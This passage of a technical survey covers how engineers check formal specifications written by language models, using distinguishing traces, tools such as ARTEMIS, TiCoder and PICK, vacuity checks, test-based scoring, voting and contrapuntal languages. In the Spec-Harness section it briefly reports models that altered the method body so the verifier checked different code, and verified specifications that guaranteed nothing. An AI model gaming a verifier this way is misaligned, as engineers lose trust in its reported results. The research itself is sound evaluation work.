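If the models describe runs of a system, such a case is a distinguishing trace. For two candidates, Φ1 and Φ2, it is any trace that satisfies

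(Φ1 ∧ ¬Φ2) ∨ (¬Φ1 ∧ Φ2)

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The first half describes traces that only Φ1 allows, and the second half describes traces that only Φ2 allows. For A and C, a solver can satisfy only the second half, because C allows everything that A allows. If no trace satisfies either half, the two candidates are equivalent, and the tool can drop one of them without asking anything.

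Siu and colleagues suggested asking people which of several specifications is right. Distinguishing traces let the engineer choose without reading the specifications.

### Two questions for four valve readings

Suppose the pressure is over the limit at step 0 and at no other time. The tool shows the engineer two traces and asks whether each is acceptable. The four readings would give these answers:

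| Reading | Trace 1: valve open at step 2 only | Trace 2: valve open at step 0 only |
|---|---|---|
| A: open at the same step | no | yes |
| B: open at the next step | no | no |
| C: open then or at some later step | yes | yes |
| D: open at some strictly later step | yes | no |

Each of the four readings has a different pair of answers, so two questions are enough to identify the one the engineer meant. Two is also the minimum, because k yes-or-no answers can separate at most 2^k readings.

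Now suppose the engineer meant that the valve must open within five steps. Both traces are acceptable, so the engineer correctly answers yes twice, and the tool returns C, which has no deadline. That model is far too weak, because the intended reading was not among the candidates.

The tool could not have detected the missing reading, because each of the four possible pairs of answers fits exactly one candidate. Other missing readings would also go undetected. For example, an engineer who wanted the valve to be open at both step 0 and step 1 would answer no twice and get B, which only requires it to be open at step 1.

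A third question, about a trace in which the valve first opens at step 6, would expose the missing deadline. C allows this trace and the engineer would reject it, which would leave no candidates. However, the tool generates questions from disagreements between candidates, so it cannot generate this one once only C is left. It therefore has to test the last candidate separately, for instance by showing the engineer boundary examples such as a very late opening, and request new candidates from the formaliser if the engineer objects.

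### Teaching tasks to a robot

Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, used the method in LTLTalk, a tool for giving tasks to a simulated robot on a grid. The user types a command and then demonstrates it once by steering the robot. In one example, the command is to take one red item from square (7, 4). LTLTalk produces four candidates that fit the demonstration:

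- pick up one red item there;
- pick up one item of any colour there;
- pick up every red item there;
- cross a wet tile first, then pick up every red item there.

LTLTalk then generates a new layout in which the square holds only a green triangle and shows the robot taking it. The user rejects this, which eliminates the second candidate. The next layout has two red items, and the robot takes one without crossing a wet tile. The user accepts this, which eliminates the last two wrong candidates and leaves the right one.

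Gavran and colleagues found that most tasks took one demonstration and fewer than four questions. They ask for only one demonstration because people find it easy to show how to do a task but confusing to show how not to do it. LTLTalk generates its own counterexamples by assuming that every action in the demonstration was necessary and that the task was incomplete until the end. If a user picked up something unnecessary along the way, those counterexamples could be wrong.

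### Halving the candidates

LTLTalk chooses its traces by comparing two candidates at a time. In the worst case, each answer eliminates only one candidate, so narrowing n candidates to one takes n − 1 questions. That is tolerable for four candidates but not for hundreds.

ARTEMIS, Mendoza and colleagues' tool for translating English requirements into temporal logic, counts how many candidate translations allow each possible trace and how many forbid it. It then asks the engineer about the trace for which the smaller of the two counts is largest. Ideally, either answer eliminates half the candidates. A thousand candidates would then need about ten questions, and doubling the number of candidates would add one more.

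This method works well for deadlines. Suppose there are 16 candidates, which require the valve to open within 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 15 steps. A trace in which the valve first opens at step 8 splits them into two groups of eight, and continuing to halve them leaves one candidate after four questions. If the candidates instead required the valve to first open after exactly 0 steps, exactly 1 step and so on, no trace would satisfy more than one of them. Each "no" would eliminate a single candidate, and the search could take 15 questions. Mendoza and colleagues prove that sets of candidates that cannot be halved become rare as the number of candidates grows, but the proof treats all combinations of candidates as equally likely, and a language model does not write candidates at random.

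ARTEMIS also makes each trace easier to judge by asking about one fragment of a requirement at a time. One example is an aircraft requirement to "latch an autopilot pullup" when sensor readings exceed their limits, provided the pilot is not in control and nothing has failed. A language model splits the sentence into three fragments and writes candidates for each in FRET's structured English. The trigger, "exceeding sensor limits", has two candidates, "upon limit" and "whenever limit". The response has nine, including "immediately", "eventually" and "at the next timepoint".

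The engineer first confirms that the fragments together leave nothing out and add nothing. The traces about the response then show only one variable, whether the autopilot is commanding a pull-up. Three answers narrow the nine candidates to "at the next timepoint", while LTLTalk's approach could take eight answers.

This works only if we can infer something about the whole formula from a verdict on a fragment. ARTEMIS gives each fragment a short stand-in formula, such as X pullup for "at the next timepoint". It checks that, however the rest of the sentence is completed, some sequence of values for the other variables makes the stand-in and the full formula always agree. So if the engineer rejects a trace that the stand-in allows, every full formula containing that fragment must also allow something the engineer would reject.

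Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 requirements from five datasets, for systems that included a medical ventilator, robots for nuclear sites and a Lockheed Martin autopilot. Four datasets used FRET's language and the fifth used another form of structured English. Given the same candidates, ARTEMIS never needed more than 11 traces for a requirement, while LTLTalk needed as many as 93. The average difference was smaller, with ARTEMIS needing 1.74 times fewer traces overall and 2.52 times fewer for requirements with more than ten candidates. Its traces also had fewer variables, a little over three on average.

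A program, not a person, answered these questions. It accepted or rejected each trace according to a formula that an expert considered plausible, so the experiment did not account for misread traces, fatigue or second thoughts. Mendoza and colleagues call the effort of checking the fragments negligible, but they did not measure it. The results therefore show how many answers the method needs if all are correct, but not how often an engineer would answer correctly.

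### When the right reading is missing

The same experiments suggest that a missing candidate is a common problem. ARTEMIS asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for up to 1,000 candidates per requirement, telling it each time to avoid repeating earlier ones. For 31 of the 218 requirements (14%), no candidate matched any formula that the experts considered plausible, even though they listed as many as 64 for a single requirement.

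Mendoza and colleagues added expert-written formulas to the candidates before counting the traces, so that every requirement had at least one plausible answer. The maximum of 11 traces therefore applies to searches that were guaranteed to succeed. Without the added formulas, the engineer would have answered every question and ended up with either a wrong formula or no candidates left for about one requirement in seven.

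Shorter lists are riskier. ARTEMIS was tested on 101 requirements that an earlier tool could not handle because of their structure. With only ten candidates per requirement, it found a plausible formula for 61% of them using Gemini and 27% using GPT-4.1. Newer models would probably do better, but a model that misunderstands a word, as GPT-5 did with "colleagues", may misunderstand it in every candidate. The candidates would then all give the word the same wrong meaning, and the engineer would not be asked about it.

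A tool can consider more candidates if it doesn't rely on a language model to supply them. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) list every formula up to a certain length, discard those that contradict the answers so far, and ask about the rest. They note that LTLTalk limits its candidates and may exclude the right one. In tests with a simulated user and 36 target formulas, their program found the right formula every time, even when it started from millions of candidates, as long as it checked its current guess against every other remaining formula.

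When the program compared its guess with only three rivals before stopping, it failed much more often. Depending on how it chose those rivals, it found the right formula in 64 to 100 of 100 runs on unrestricted traces, and in 40 to 64 of 80 runs when the traces had to obey the rules of a simulated environment. The three rivals were often the current guess written differently, so the program had no questions to ask even though formulas with different meanings remained.

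Listing every formula doesn't rescue the five-step deadline either. In basic operators, "within five steps" becomes

G(p → (v ∨ X(v ∨ X(v ∨ X(v ∨ X(v ∨ X v))))))

which contains 19 variables and operators. The largest search that Roy and Huang report covered formulas with up to nine, and it already took more than a minute and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. A language model can write the longer formula easily if it thinks of a deadline, so the two sources of candidates have different gaps.

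### Studies with people

The best-known study with people concerns code rather than formal models. It tested TiCoder, a tool from Microsoft Research and two universities that chooses between AI-written programs by asking a programmer about test cases. In Lahiri's example, the programmer requests a program that finds the elements shared by two lists. TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the programmer says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep the duplicate.

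The first paper on the tool, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), used simulated answers and left a user study for later. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, carried one out with 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. For each of three short tasks, GPT-3.5 had written four faulty programs, and the researchers added a correct one. Participants had to find the correct program, and each used a different version of the assistant for each task:

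| Version | Correct judgements | Self-reported mental workload (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 40% | 45 |
| First asks whether two test results are right | 84% | 28 |
| First asks the user to supply the two results | 64% | 30 |

Both versions with questions significantly reduced the reported workload, but only the improvement in correct judgements from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. People who answered questions finished slightly sooner on average, though that difference was not significant.

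Part of the gain came from having fewer programs to inspect. People who answered the questions correctly saw three or four programs instead of five, which raised the chance of a correct random guess from 20% to between 25% and 33%. That increase is much too small to explain the whole improvement. The tests also gave people concrete examples to use when examining the remaining programs.

One task suggests that the yes-or-no version may have looked better than it is because of the particular questions it asked. The program had to find the smallest number, counting up from 0, that was missing from a sorted list. Everyone who was asked whether [1, 2, 4, 6] should give 0 correctly said yes. When people had to supply the answer themselves, half of them wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that some of those who agreed with 0 might have missed the mistake if the assistant had proposed 3. But people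 didn't simply approve whatever they saw, because in another task everyone rejected both proposed results, which were wrong.

The study also didn't test what happens when none of the candidates is correct, because every set of five programs included a correct one. The participants were programmers who could read and run the candidates, which an engineer can't do with temporal logic formulas.

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that engineer's situation. It presents PICK, a tool that works on temporal logic, access-control policies, and regular expressions (patterns for matching text). PICK usually starts with about four candidates and shows the user two cases at a time. In user studies, people were significantly more accurate with PICK on regular expressions and access-control policies.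 On temporal logic, novices did as well as participants trained in it.

The result for novices is the most relevant one for engineers, but training does not guarantee accuracy. *Little Tricky Logic* showed that even researchers made mistakes.

### Wrong answers and uncertain ones

Under strict elimination, if the right candidate is on the list and the engineer gives one wrong answer, the tool discards that candidate and later answers can't bring it back. In the TiCoder study, a participant who misjudged a test no longer saw any correct program. If an engineer gets each answer wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all k answers are right is 0.95^k, which is 90% for two questions, 57% for 11 and less than 1% for 93. ARTEMIS's shorter searches therefore save time and make it less likely that a mistake eliminates the right candidate.

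PICK tolerates a mistaken answer by counting votes. When a user accepts a case, each candidate that allows it gets a vote in favour, and each that forbids it gets a vote against. When a user rejects a case, the candidates that allow it get a vote against, but the others get no vote in favour, because forbidding a wrong case doesn't show that a candidate is right. A candidate is eliminated after two votes against it and needs at least one in its favour to win. Users can also change earlier answers, which can bring back an eliminated candidate.

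This tolerance has a price. In one example, PICK takes four answers to choose among four patterns for Unix file paths, twice the minimum. It can also make a missing candidate harder to detect. Take the engineer who wants the valve to open within five steps, and suppose the tool asks about these four traces, each with the valve open at a single step:

| Valve open at | Engineer's answer | Votes against |
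|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | accept | A, B |
| Step 0 | accept | B, D |
| Step 6 | reject | C, D |
| Step 9 | reject | C, D |

B and C each have two votes against them and D has three, so all three drop out. A wins, with one vote against it and one for it, from step 0. But A is too strong, because it rules out opening at step 2, which the engineer has already said is acceptable. Under strict elimination, the same four answers would have left no candidate, which would have been a useful warning. A tool that tolerates mistakes should therefore show the engineer any answer that contradicts the winner before accepting that winner.

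Prasad and colleagues treat an empty list of remaining readings as informative. The engineer may have clicked the wrong button, the language model may have missed the right reading, or the engineer may not yet have a consistent idea of what the system should do. PICK lists all the earlier answers together so the engineer can check for a wrong click first.

Engineers also need to be able to skip a question. Fakhoury and colleagues call the option to skip a test "imperative", because a forced guess can remove every correct candidate. "Don't know" can mean several things. TiCoder offers "undefined" for inputs the program isn't meant to handle, such as a negative number for a square-root function. PICK offers "unsure", which doesn't affect any candidate. An engineer might also have no preference between two behaviours, or might need to ask a colleague.

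If the engineer says the case can't arise, the model needs an assumption that excludes it. If either behaviour would do, the specification should allow both, because choosing one could make it too strong. If the engineer hasn't decided, the question should stay open in the project's records, because discarding it would leave the formaliser's guess in place.

### Clarifying questions in plain English

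A verdict on a trace doesn't include a reason. An engineer might reject trace 2 because the valve opened too early or because it closed too soon, and the tool would eliminate the same candidates in both cases. An open question such as "How soon does the valve have to open?" can elicit more information, including a reading that nobody had proposed. If the engineer answers "within five steps", the formaliser has a new candidate.

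The engineer's answer to an open question is also in English, so it can be ambiguous too. If the pressure exceeds the limit at step 0, "within five steps" could include step 5 or stop at step 4. Asking the engineer whether a trace in which the valve first opens at step 5 is acceptable would settle that. It therefore works well to use open questions to find new readings and distinguishing traces to check how the formaliser understood them.

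Roy and Huang combined them in this way. Their program can ask general questions, such as whether something required is missing, and the user can answer yes, no or unsure. If the answer is yes, the program asks what is missing and when it is required. In one example, a robot has to deliver each object before it picks up another. The user replies that a delivery should follow a pickup, which becomes G(pickup → F deliver). This formula captures only part of the requirement, but it reduces the traces the user has to judge from 20 to 16.

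If the program uses replies to discard candidates, a wrong reply can permanently remove the right formula. In the simulations, correct replies used this way reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. Incorrect replies to the general questions lowered the share of runs that found the right formula from 100% to 74% on unrestricted traces and to 54% in the simulated environments. Incorrect replies to the more specific questions lowered it to 58% on unrestricted traces. But when the program used the general replies only to decide which candidates to consider first, incorrect ones never prevented it from finding the right formula. So a tool should probably use an engineer's loose remarks only to order its questions, and discard candidates only based on the engineer's verdicts on concrete cases.

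Roy and Huang did not test translating the engineer's English reply into a formula, and they leave studies with human users to future work. In a real tool, a language model would probably translate the reply and could get it wrong, just as it got the requirement wrong.

Concrete cases also help people ask questions of their own. In the TiCoder study, participants without test cases struggled to say what confused them about the phrase "increasing contiguous subsequence" until they made up an example. Those who had seen tests could point to them. An engineer who can't state an objection in general terms may find it easier to say "like this one, but the valve should have closed by now".

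### How many questions to ask

The first question usually helps most. When Fakhoury and colleagues simulated perfect answers on 427 short programming problems, GPT-4's top-ranked program was correct for 67% of the problems before any questions, 82% after one question and 84% after five. More questions could add little, because GPT-4's 100 attempts included a correct program for only 87% of the problems. Once accuracy is close to that limit, generating a new candidate helps more than asking another question.

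Identifying an exact formula takes more questions. Roy and Huang's program needed an average of 16 verdicts per formula on unrestricted traces, including ten on an initial sample of random traces, and as many as 32 for the longer formulas. At the average rate, an engineer with 100 requirements would have to judge about 1,600 traces. Prasad and colleagues warn that too many questions, however simple, exhaust people and cause mistakes.

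A tool can ask the engineer fewer questions if it asks only about runs that can actually happen. In Roy and Huang's environments, where a taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up, the program needed an average of 2.5 questions beyond the initial sample, compared with 6.2 on unrestricted traces. The engineer also doesn't have to judge absurd cases. But this approach depends on a correct description of the environment. If the description wrongly rules out a stuck valve, the tool will never ask what should happen when the valve sticks.

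A language model can also answer some of the questions, as in *Learning Automata from Demonstrations, Examples, and Natural Language*, where a model judges whether particular runs belong to a task. This takes none of the engineer's time, but the answers then depend on the model's reading of the requirement, which the questions were supposed to check.

Random examples are a poor substitute for chosen ones. If a formula gives the right verdict on P randomly drawn traces, one can be 95% confident that it is wrong on no more than about 3/P of such traces, or 5% for 60 traces. But the remaining errors may lie in rare cases. In the simulated environments, 60 random traces exposed only three of the 135 wrong formulas that Roy and Huang tested, and 300 exposed 21. The formulas that 300 traces missed were wrong on an estimated 0.2% of runs at most, but for a pressure valve those runs could include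 the emergency.

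## Automatic checks before the engineer is consulted

Software can find some faults in a model without taking up the engineer's limited time. It can detect rules that contradict each other, guarantees that exclude nothing, and specifications that accept a wrong answer. Some of these checks need only the model, while others also need the requirement or examples of correct behaviour.

### Rules that hold because nothing happens

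In a consistency check, a solver looks for a trace that satisfies every rule at once, as LTLGuard's solver does. If there isn't one, no system can obey the model. But passing the check means little when the rules have the form "if this happens, do that". Take two rules for the valve, where m stands for "the system is in maintenance mode":

- G(p → v): whenever the pressure is over the limit, the valve is open.
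- G(m → not v): whenever the system is in maintenance mode, the valve is shut.

The rules conflict if the pressure goes over the limit during maintenance. A solver will still report that they are consistent, because both hold on a trace in which the pressure stays low and no maintenance happens. To find the conflict, a tool has to search for a trace in which p and m are true at the same step. No such trace satisfies both rules, so the model in effect rules out the pressure going over the limit during maintenance. The engineer then has to decide whether that is safe to assume and, if not, which rule should take precedence.

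A rule can also hold vacuously, meaning it is true only because its trigger never occurs. Suppose the limit is 10 bar, but the formal model of the equipment lets the pressure vary only between 0 and 8 bar. Then p is false at every step, and a verifier will prove reading A, G(p → v), for a controller that never opens the valve. It will also prove B, C and D, and even the opposite rule, G(p → not v).

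To detect this, a tool can search the model of the equipment for a run that satisfies F p, in which the pressure goes over the limit at least once. If there is no such run, the proof gives no evidence about the valve. The pressure range in the model may be wrong, or it may be right because another device keeps the pressure below 10 bar. The check can't help the engineer choose between readings A, B, C and D, because all four pass once the modelled pressure can reach 11 bar.

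Contracts for programs have the same weakness. Every program obeys a contract that guarantees nothing or whose assumptions no input can satisfy. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 specifications of Java methods that a verifier had accepted, most of them written by language models. Of these, 22.7% guaranteed nothing about the result, and more than half of that group were just the original program with no specification added. In another 5.6% of the 14,936, the model had changed the code, usually the body of the method, so the verifier had checked a different program.

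Software can easily catch both problems by inspecting the text. A guarantee that is present but nearly empty, such as a promise that a count will not be negative, is harder to catch. The share of accepted specifications with no guarantee depended heavily on the prompts. It was about a third with two of the three sets of prompts and 2.6% with the other.

### Scoring a specification by tests

A good specification accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, turned this into an automatic score that needs no program, only some inputs with known correct outputs:

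1. Check that the specification accepts each correct output.
2. Alter each output in up to five ways, for example by dropping an element from a list or adding one.
3. Calculate the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects.

Lahiri scored the common-elements contract that reviewers had labelled "strong". GPT-4 had written it with two guarantees:

- if x is in the result, then x is in both arrays;
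- no number appears twice in the result.

For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the correct result is [4, 5]. The contract gives these verdicts:

| Result | Contract's verdict | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | accept | accept |
| [6] | reject | reject |
| [4] | accept | reject |
| [5] | accept | reject |
| empty list | accept | reject |

The contract scored 0.6, meaning it rejected 60% of the altered outputs. The mistake is in the first guarantee, which excludes numbers that don't belong in the result but doesn't require the ones that do. Replacing "if" with "exactly when" fixes this. The result must then include both 4 and 5, because they are in both arrays, so the contract also rejects the outputs in the last three rows of the table.

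The score showed that at least two more contracts were weak, though reviewers had labelled them strong. One was for finding the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it required only that the result be at least as large as every difference. For [1, 2, 3], it would accept 1,000, although the answer is 2. In most other cases, the scores agreed with the reviewers.

The method depends on the tests being right. Three specifications labelled strong rejected an output listed as correct because somebody had copied the tests wrongly. One test, for example, listed the cube of 5 as 25. The software can report that a test and a specification conflict, but not which of them is wrong. The score is also harder to interpret when a task has several correct answers, because an altered output may be correct too, and a perfect specification will then accept it.

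#### Assumptions need tests too

A contract can be wrong in its assumptions as well as its guarantees. Misu and colleagues describe a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves every other character alone. A language model wrote a contract for it that required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so a program that turned "b" into "Q" would satisfy it. The contract's assumptions also ruled out characters such as "+" and "~", which the method handles.

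An older scoring method plants faults in the program and counts how many of the faulty versions fail verification. It gave this contract 0.36, an empty one 0.09 and an exact one 0.94. Half of the problem was an unnecessary assumption, but removing it raised the score only to 0.39. A formaliser can't tell from the score which clause to change.

Misu and colleagues calculate four scores for a contract. For its assumptions, they measure how many valid inputs it accepts and how many invalid ones it rejects. For its guarantees, they measure how many correct outputs it accepts and how many altered ones it rejects. When three coding agents received these scores as feedback, they wrote adequate contracts for more tasks, as measured on tests they had not seen.

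Of the specifications that passed the verifier, only 35.6% both accepted most correct outputs and rejected most altered ones. These scores are a rough guide, since the automatic verdict on whether a specification was adequate matched that of two doctoral students for 67 of the 100 specifications they rated. The tests also came from running an existing implementation. This works for describing existing code, but an engineer specifying a new pressure controller has no correct program to run.

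#### When a proof fails

Software can't always run a specification on a test, because a condition such as "for every number" may cover infinitely many cases. Lahiri instead uses a verifier to try to prove that the specification accepts an output, and counts a failed proof as a rejection. A proof can also fail because the verifier stopped without reaching an answer. Lahiri thinks this is unlikely when the verifier has just proved that the specification accepts the correct output, but the tool could check only 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection.

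Misu and colleagues use a stricter tool, which tries to prove that the specification accepts the output and, separately, that the specification rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the tool leaves the test out of the score. It also discards the result if both succeed, which can happen when the definitions that the specification relies on contradict each other, because anything can be proved from a contradiction.

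When these proofs are hard, the pass rate can reflect their difficulty more than the quality of the specifications. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had six language models from 2025 or earlier write specifications for 164 short programming problems in Rocq, a proof checker. Gemini 3 Pro Preview then tried to prove that each specification accepted the correct outputs, about 756 per problem. Gemini also had the highest pass rate as a writer, with 28% of its specifications passing all the tests. Specifications written and reviewed by specialists for the same problems passed only 30% of the time.

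The specialists surely didn't get 70% of their specifications wrong, so the prover must have caused many of the failures. Some of Gemini's failures did come from its specifications, since 22% of them weren't valid Rocq. When a specification is valid Rocq, a failed proof is a reason to recheck it, but not to reject it.

### Wrong answers that people really gave

Altered outputs are useful only if they resemble mistakes that a program might make. Verus-SpecGym, the benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues, takes many of its wrong answers from Codeforces, a programming contest site where competitors try to break each other's programs by submitting difficult inputs. When an attack succeeds, the program's output is a realistic wrong answer. The benchmark also takes invalid inputs from rejected attacks.

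Fewer specifications passed when Agarwal and colleagues added invalid inputs and wrong outputs to tests that had only valid inputs and correct outputs. GPT-5.3 Codex's pass rate on the 581 problems fell from 77% to 58%, Claude Opus 4.6's from 59% to 51%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 82% to 78%.

In one problem, a program must split all the whole numbers in a range into pairs whose members have no common factor except 1. For 3 to 6, the pairs (3, 4) and (5, 6) are a correct answer. GPT-5.3 Codex's specification required every number to be in the range, no number to appear twice, and no pair to consist of two even numbers. It therefore accepted (3, 6) and (4, 5), although 3 and 6 are both divisible by 3. A competitor's program had given that answer.

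Simple alterations would have missed this fault. If a tool changes any one number in (3, 4) and (5, 6), the new number either repeats one of the others or falls outside the range. The faulty specification rejects every such change, so it would get a perfect score on this input.

Codeforces has a large supply of tests and attacks, but most engineering projects don't. The formaliser could write the tests itself, but it may then repeat its misreading, as GPT-5 did with "colleagues" in the Alloy study.

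### Why the most common answer can be wrong

GPT-5.3 Codex tried each problem in Verus-SpecGym three times. At least one attempt was right for 76% of the problems, but all three were right for only 35%. A tool that could recognise the right attempt would help a great deal. If there are no tests, the obvious method is voting. The model formalises the requirement many times, a solver groups the specifications that mean the same thing, and the tool chooses one from the largest group.

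Voting works if wrong answers are scattered among many small groups. It fails if the model tends to make the same mistake, as in HumanEval/135, the problem from Dai and colleagues about the last place where a list of numbers drops. Eight of the 30 specifications shared an error, and only five were right. The two groups said:

- Wrong: the result is −1, or it is the last position with a drop.
- Right: the result is the last position with a drop, or it is −1 and there is no drop.

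On [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], the only drop is at position 1, counting from 0. The wrong specification accepts both 1 and −1. A program that searches backwards from the end and stops one place too early would return −1 and pass verification.

Generating more specifications would make the wrong reading more likely to win the vote. The model gave the wrong reading about 27% of the time here and the right one about 17%. At those rates, 300 attempts would produce roughly 80 votes for the wrong reading and 50 for the right one. A tool that measured confidence by the winning margin would also report more confidence in the wrong reading.

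### Contrapuntal languages

Dai and colleagues tried to break up these shared mistakes by making the model express the same requirement in two differently structured languages. They call the languages contrapuntal, after the musical technique of combining independent melodies. The method has five steps:

1. The model writes ten specifications of the task in ordinary logic. Some or all of them may be wrong.
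2. An algorithm cuts each specification into fragments in two different ways. The fragments from one way of cutting become the vocabulary of the first language, and those from the other way become the vocabulary of the second.
3. A solver checks that both languages can express all ten specifications, but that no specification has the same structure in both. If the check fails, the algorithm tries different cuts.
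4. The model formalises the original requirement ten times in each language.
5. A solver compares the results, and the tool accepts a specification only if it is equivalent to one written in the other language.

For example, to write the specification "if p, then q", the model might need two fragments in the first language ("if p, then ___" and "q") but three in the second ("if ___, then ___", "p" and "q"). The meaning is the same, but the model can't copy the structure from one language to the other.

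The model also reuses good parts of bad specifications. In HumanEval/135, some of the fragments linked −1 to the absence of a drop. The model used these in both languages, and the tool accepted the right specification.

The evaluation used two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench. Dai and colleagues counted a specification as correct if it accepted every correct output and caught every buggy program in their tests. The table shows the percentage of accepted specifications that were correct. The middle column gives the best result among unfiltered generation, voting and a round trip through English.

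| Problems and model | Best other method | Contrapuntal languages |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-5.4 mini | 35.6 | 43.5 |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash | 58.8 | 68.5 |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash with thinking | 70.6 | 68.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 26.4 | 50.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash | 43.7 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash with thinking | 57.9 | 63.9 |

The average relative improvement was 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench. Much of the LiveCodeBench gain comes from GPT-5.4 mini, whose share of correct specifications almost doubled. Even with the new method, between 31% and 56% of the accepted specifications were wrong.

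The method also left most problems undecided. It accepted at least one specification for 29.8% of the HumanEval+ problems and 8.8% of the LiveCodeBench ones, while voting gave an answer for 73% and 49%. However, the model's initial specifications included a correct one for only 39% and 13% of the problems, so many of voting's extra answers must have been wrong. Leaving a problem undecided is safer than giving a wrong answer, but it saves the engineer no work. More than nine in ten problems as hard as those in LiveCodeBench would still need another check or a person.

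Changing the language reduced shared mistakes without eliminating them. When two specifications were both wrong, they had the same meaning 25.2% of the time on HumanEval+ if both were in ordinary logic, and 21.9% if they were in different contrapuntal languages. On LiveCodeBench, the rates were 10.1% and 5.7%. Most of the wrong acceptances occurred when none of the initial specifications was correct. Similarly, distinguishing traces can't lead to the right reading if no candidate expresses it.

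### Asking a model for a verdict

A language model can also judge a specification directly against the requirement. This needs no correct outputs and only one call, and claimcheck's experiments showed that strong judges can do well. Agarwal and colleagues compared a judge with their tests. GPT-5.3 Codex judged 527 specifications that it had written itself, with the problem statement and a few tests to help it:

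| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 310 | 26 |
| Failed the tests | 49 | 142 |

The judge missed 49 of the 191 faulty specifications, or about a quarter. It was still useful, because only 14% of the specifications it accepted were faulty, compared with 36% of all the specifications. A different model might have done better, because a model that misread the problem when writing the specification may misread it again when judging. The comparison also assumes that the tests caught every fault. Some of the 336 specifications that passed may have had faults that no test exposed, so the judge may have been right about some of the 26 it rejected from that group.

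Bursuc and colleagues also combined model judging with manual inspection in their benchmark, for which they used language models to translate thousands of specifications between Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. They had a model compare each translation with its original, partly to catch conditions that the translator had replaced with "true". When they later audited the benchmark by hand, they still found weak specifications and poor translations. Many of the weak specifications in Verus came from translation, but some in Lean were already weak in the original source, so comparing the two versions would not have revealed the problem.

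The audit's figures (9% too weak, 15% poorly translated) come only from tasks that a language model had solved. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy than strict ones, so they were probably overrepresented. A specification so strict that no program can satisfy it could never have been in the sample. The audit therefore gives some idea of how often a successful proof relies on a weak specification, but not of how often specifications are too strict.

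### What the checks can settle without the engineer

These checks are better at proving that a model is wrong than that it is right. If a correct test gives the answer as [4, 5] and the specification accepts [4], the tool can return the specification to the formaliser without asking anyone. It can also return a set of rules that no system could satisfy.

A model that passes every automatic check may still be wrong. Suppose the engineer meant reading A of the valve requirement and the formaliser wrote C. C is consistent, and it isn't vacuous if the pressure can go over the limit. If the language model usually reads the requirement as C, then C will win a vote and may appear in both contrapuntal languages. A judge that sees only the written requirement has no good reason to reject it. A test that marked an opening at step 9 as wrong would expose the fault, but somebody has to know that the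 opening is wrong, and Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

Passing several checks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a single misreading of the requirement can make them miss the same fault. If a judge misses 26% of faults and a vote misses 40%, the share that gets past both is about 10% only if the two checks fail independently.

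Disagreement between formalisations can be more useful to the engineer than agreement. In HumanEval/154, a problem that Dai and colleagues examined, the task is to decide whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word. Rotating a word moves letters from the front to the back, so "abc" can become "bca". The problem does not specify the answer when the word to look for is empty. In ordinary logic, the largest group of specifications gave "true", and a vote would have hidden the question. In one contrapuntal language, eight of ten specifications gave "false", while in the other all ten gave "true".

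Dai and colleagues suggest turning such conflicts into questions for the user, though they haven't tested this. Here the engineer would only have to decide whether an empty word counts as a match.

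## Reviewing and revising a model over many rounds

Most of the checks so far deal with one formula or one contract. A model of a whole system may contain hundreds of clauses, and the engineer's idea of the system changes while the project runs. Nobody can approve such a model in one sitting, so the engineer has to review it in pieces and come back to it after each change. A working process has five steps:

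1. The formaliser splits the requirement into clauses that each make one demand.
2. It links each clause to the part of the formal model that expresses it.
3. The engineer checks the clauses one at a time and corrects any that are wrong.
4. The formaliser repairs only the part linked to the corrected clause.
5. The tool reruns every example the engineer has already judged, in case the repair changed a verdict.

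### Why a small repair needs a full rerun

Clauses interact, so a repair to one can spoil an agreement about another. Suppose a model says that the valve opens at some point after excess pressure, G(p → F v), and that it stays shut during maintenance, G(m → not v). The engineer has judged three traces, in all of which the pressure is over the limit only at step 5:

- Trace 1: there is no maintenance, and the valve opens at step 9. The engineer rejects this as too late.
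- Trace 2: maintenance lasts from step 4 to step 6, and the valve opens at step 7. The engineer accepts this.
- Trace 3: maintenance lasts from step 4 to step 6, and the valve never opens. The engineer rejects this.

The table shows four versions of the pressure rule, while the maintenance rule stays the same.

| Pressure rule | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Trace 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(p → F v) | allowed (wrong) | allowed | forbidden |
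| G(p → v) | forbidden | forbidden (wrong) | forbidden |
| G((p and not m) → v) | forbidden | allowed | allowed (wrong) |
| G((p and not m) → v) and G(p → F v) | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |

The second version deals with the complaint about trace 1 but doesn't allow for maintenance. The third allows for it by dropping the obligation to open the valve whenever the pressure rises during maintenance, so the valve never has to open. An engineer who looked only at trace 1 would have approved either version. A tool should therefore save rejected traces as well as accepted ones, because trace 2 reveals the flaw in the second version and trace 3 reveals the flaw in the third.

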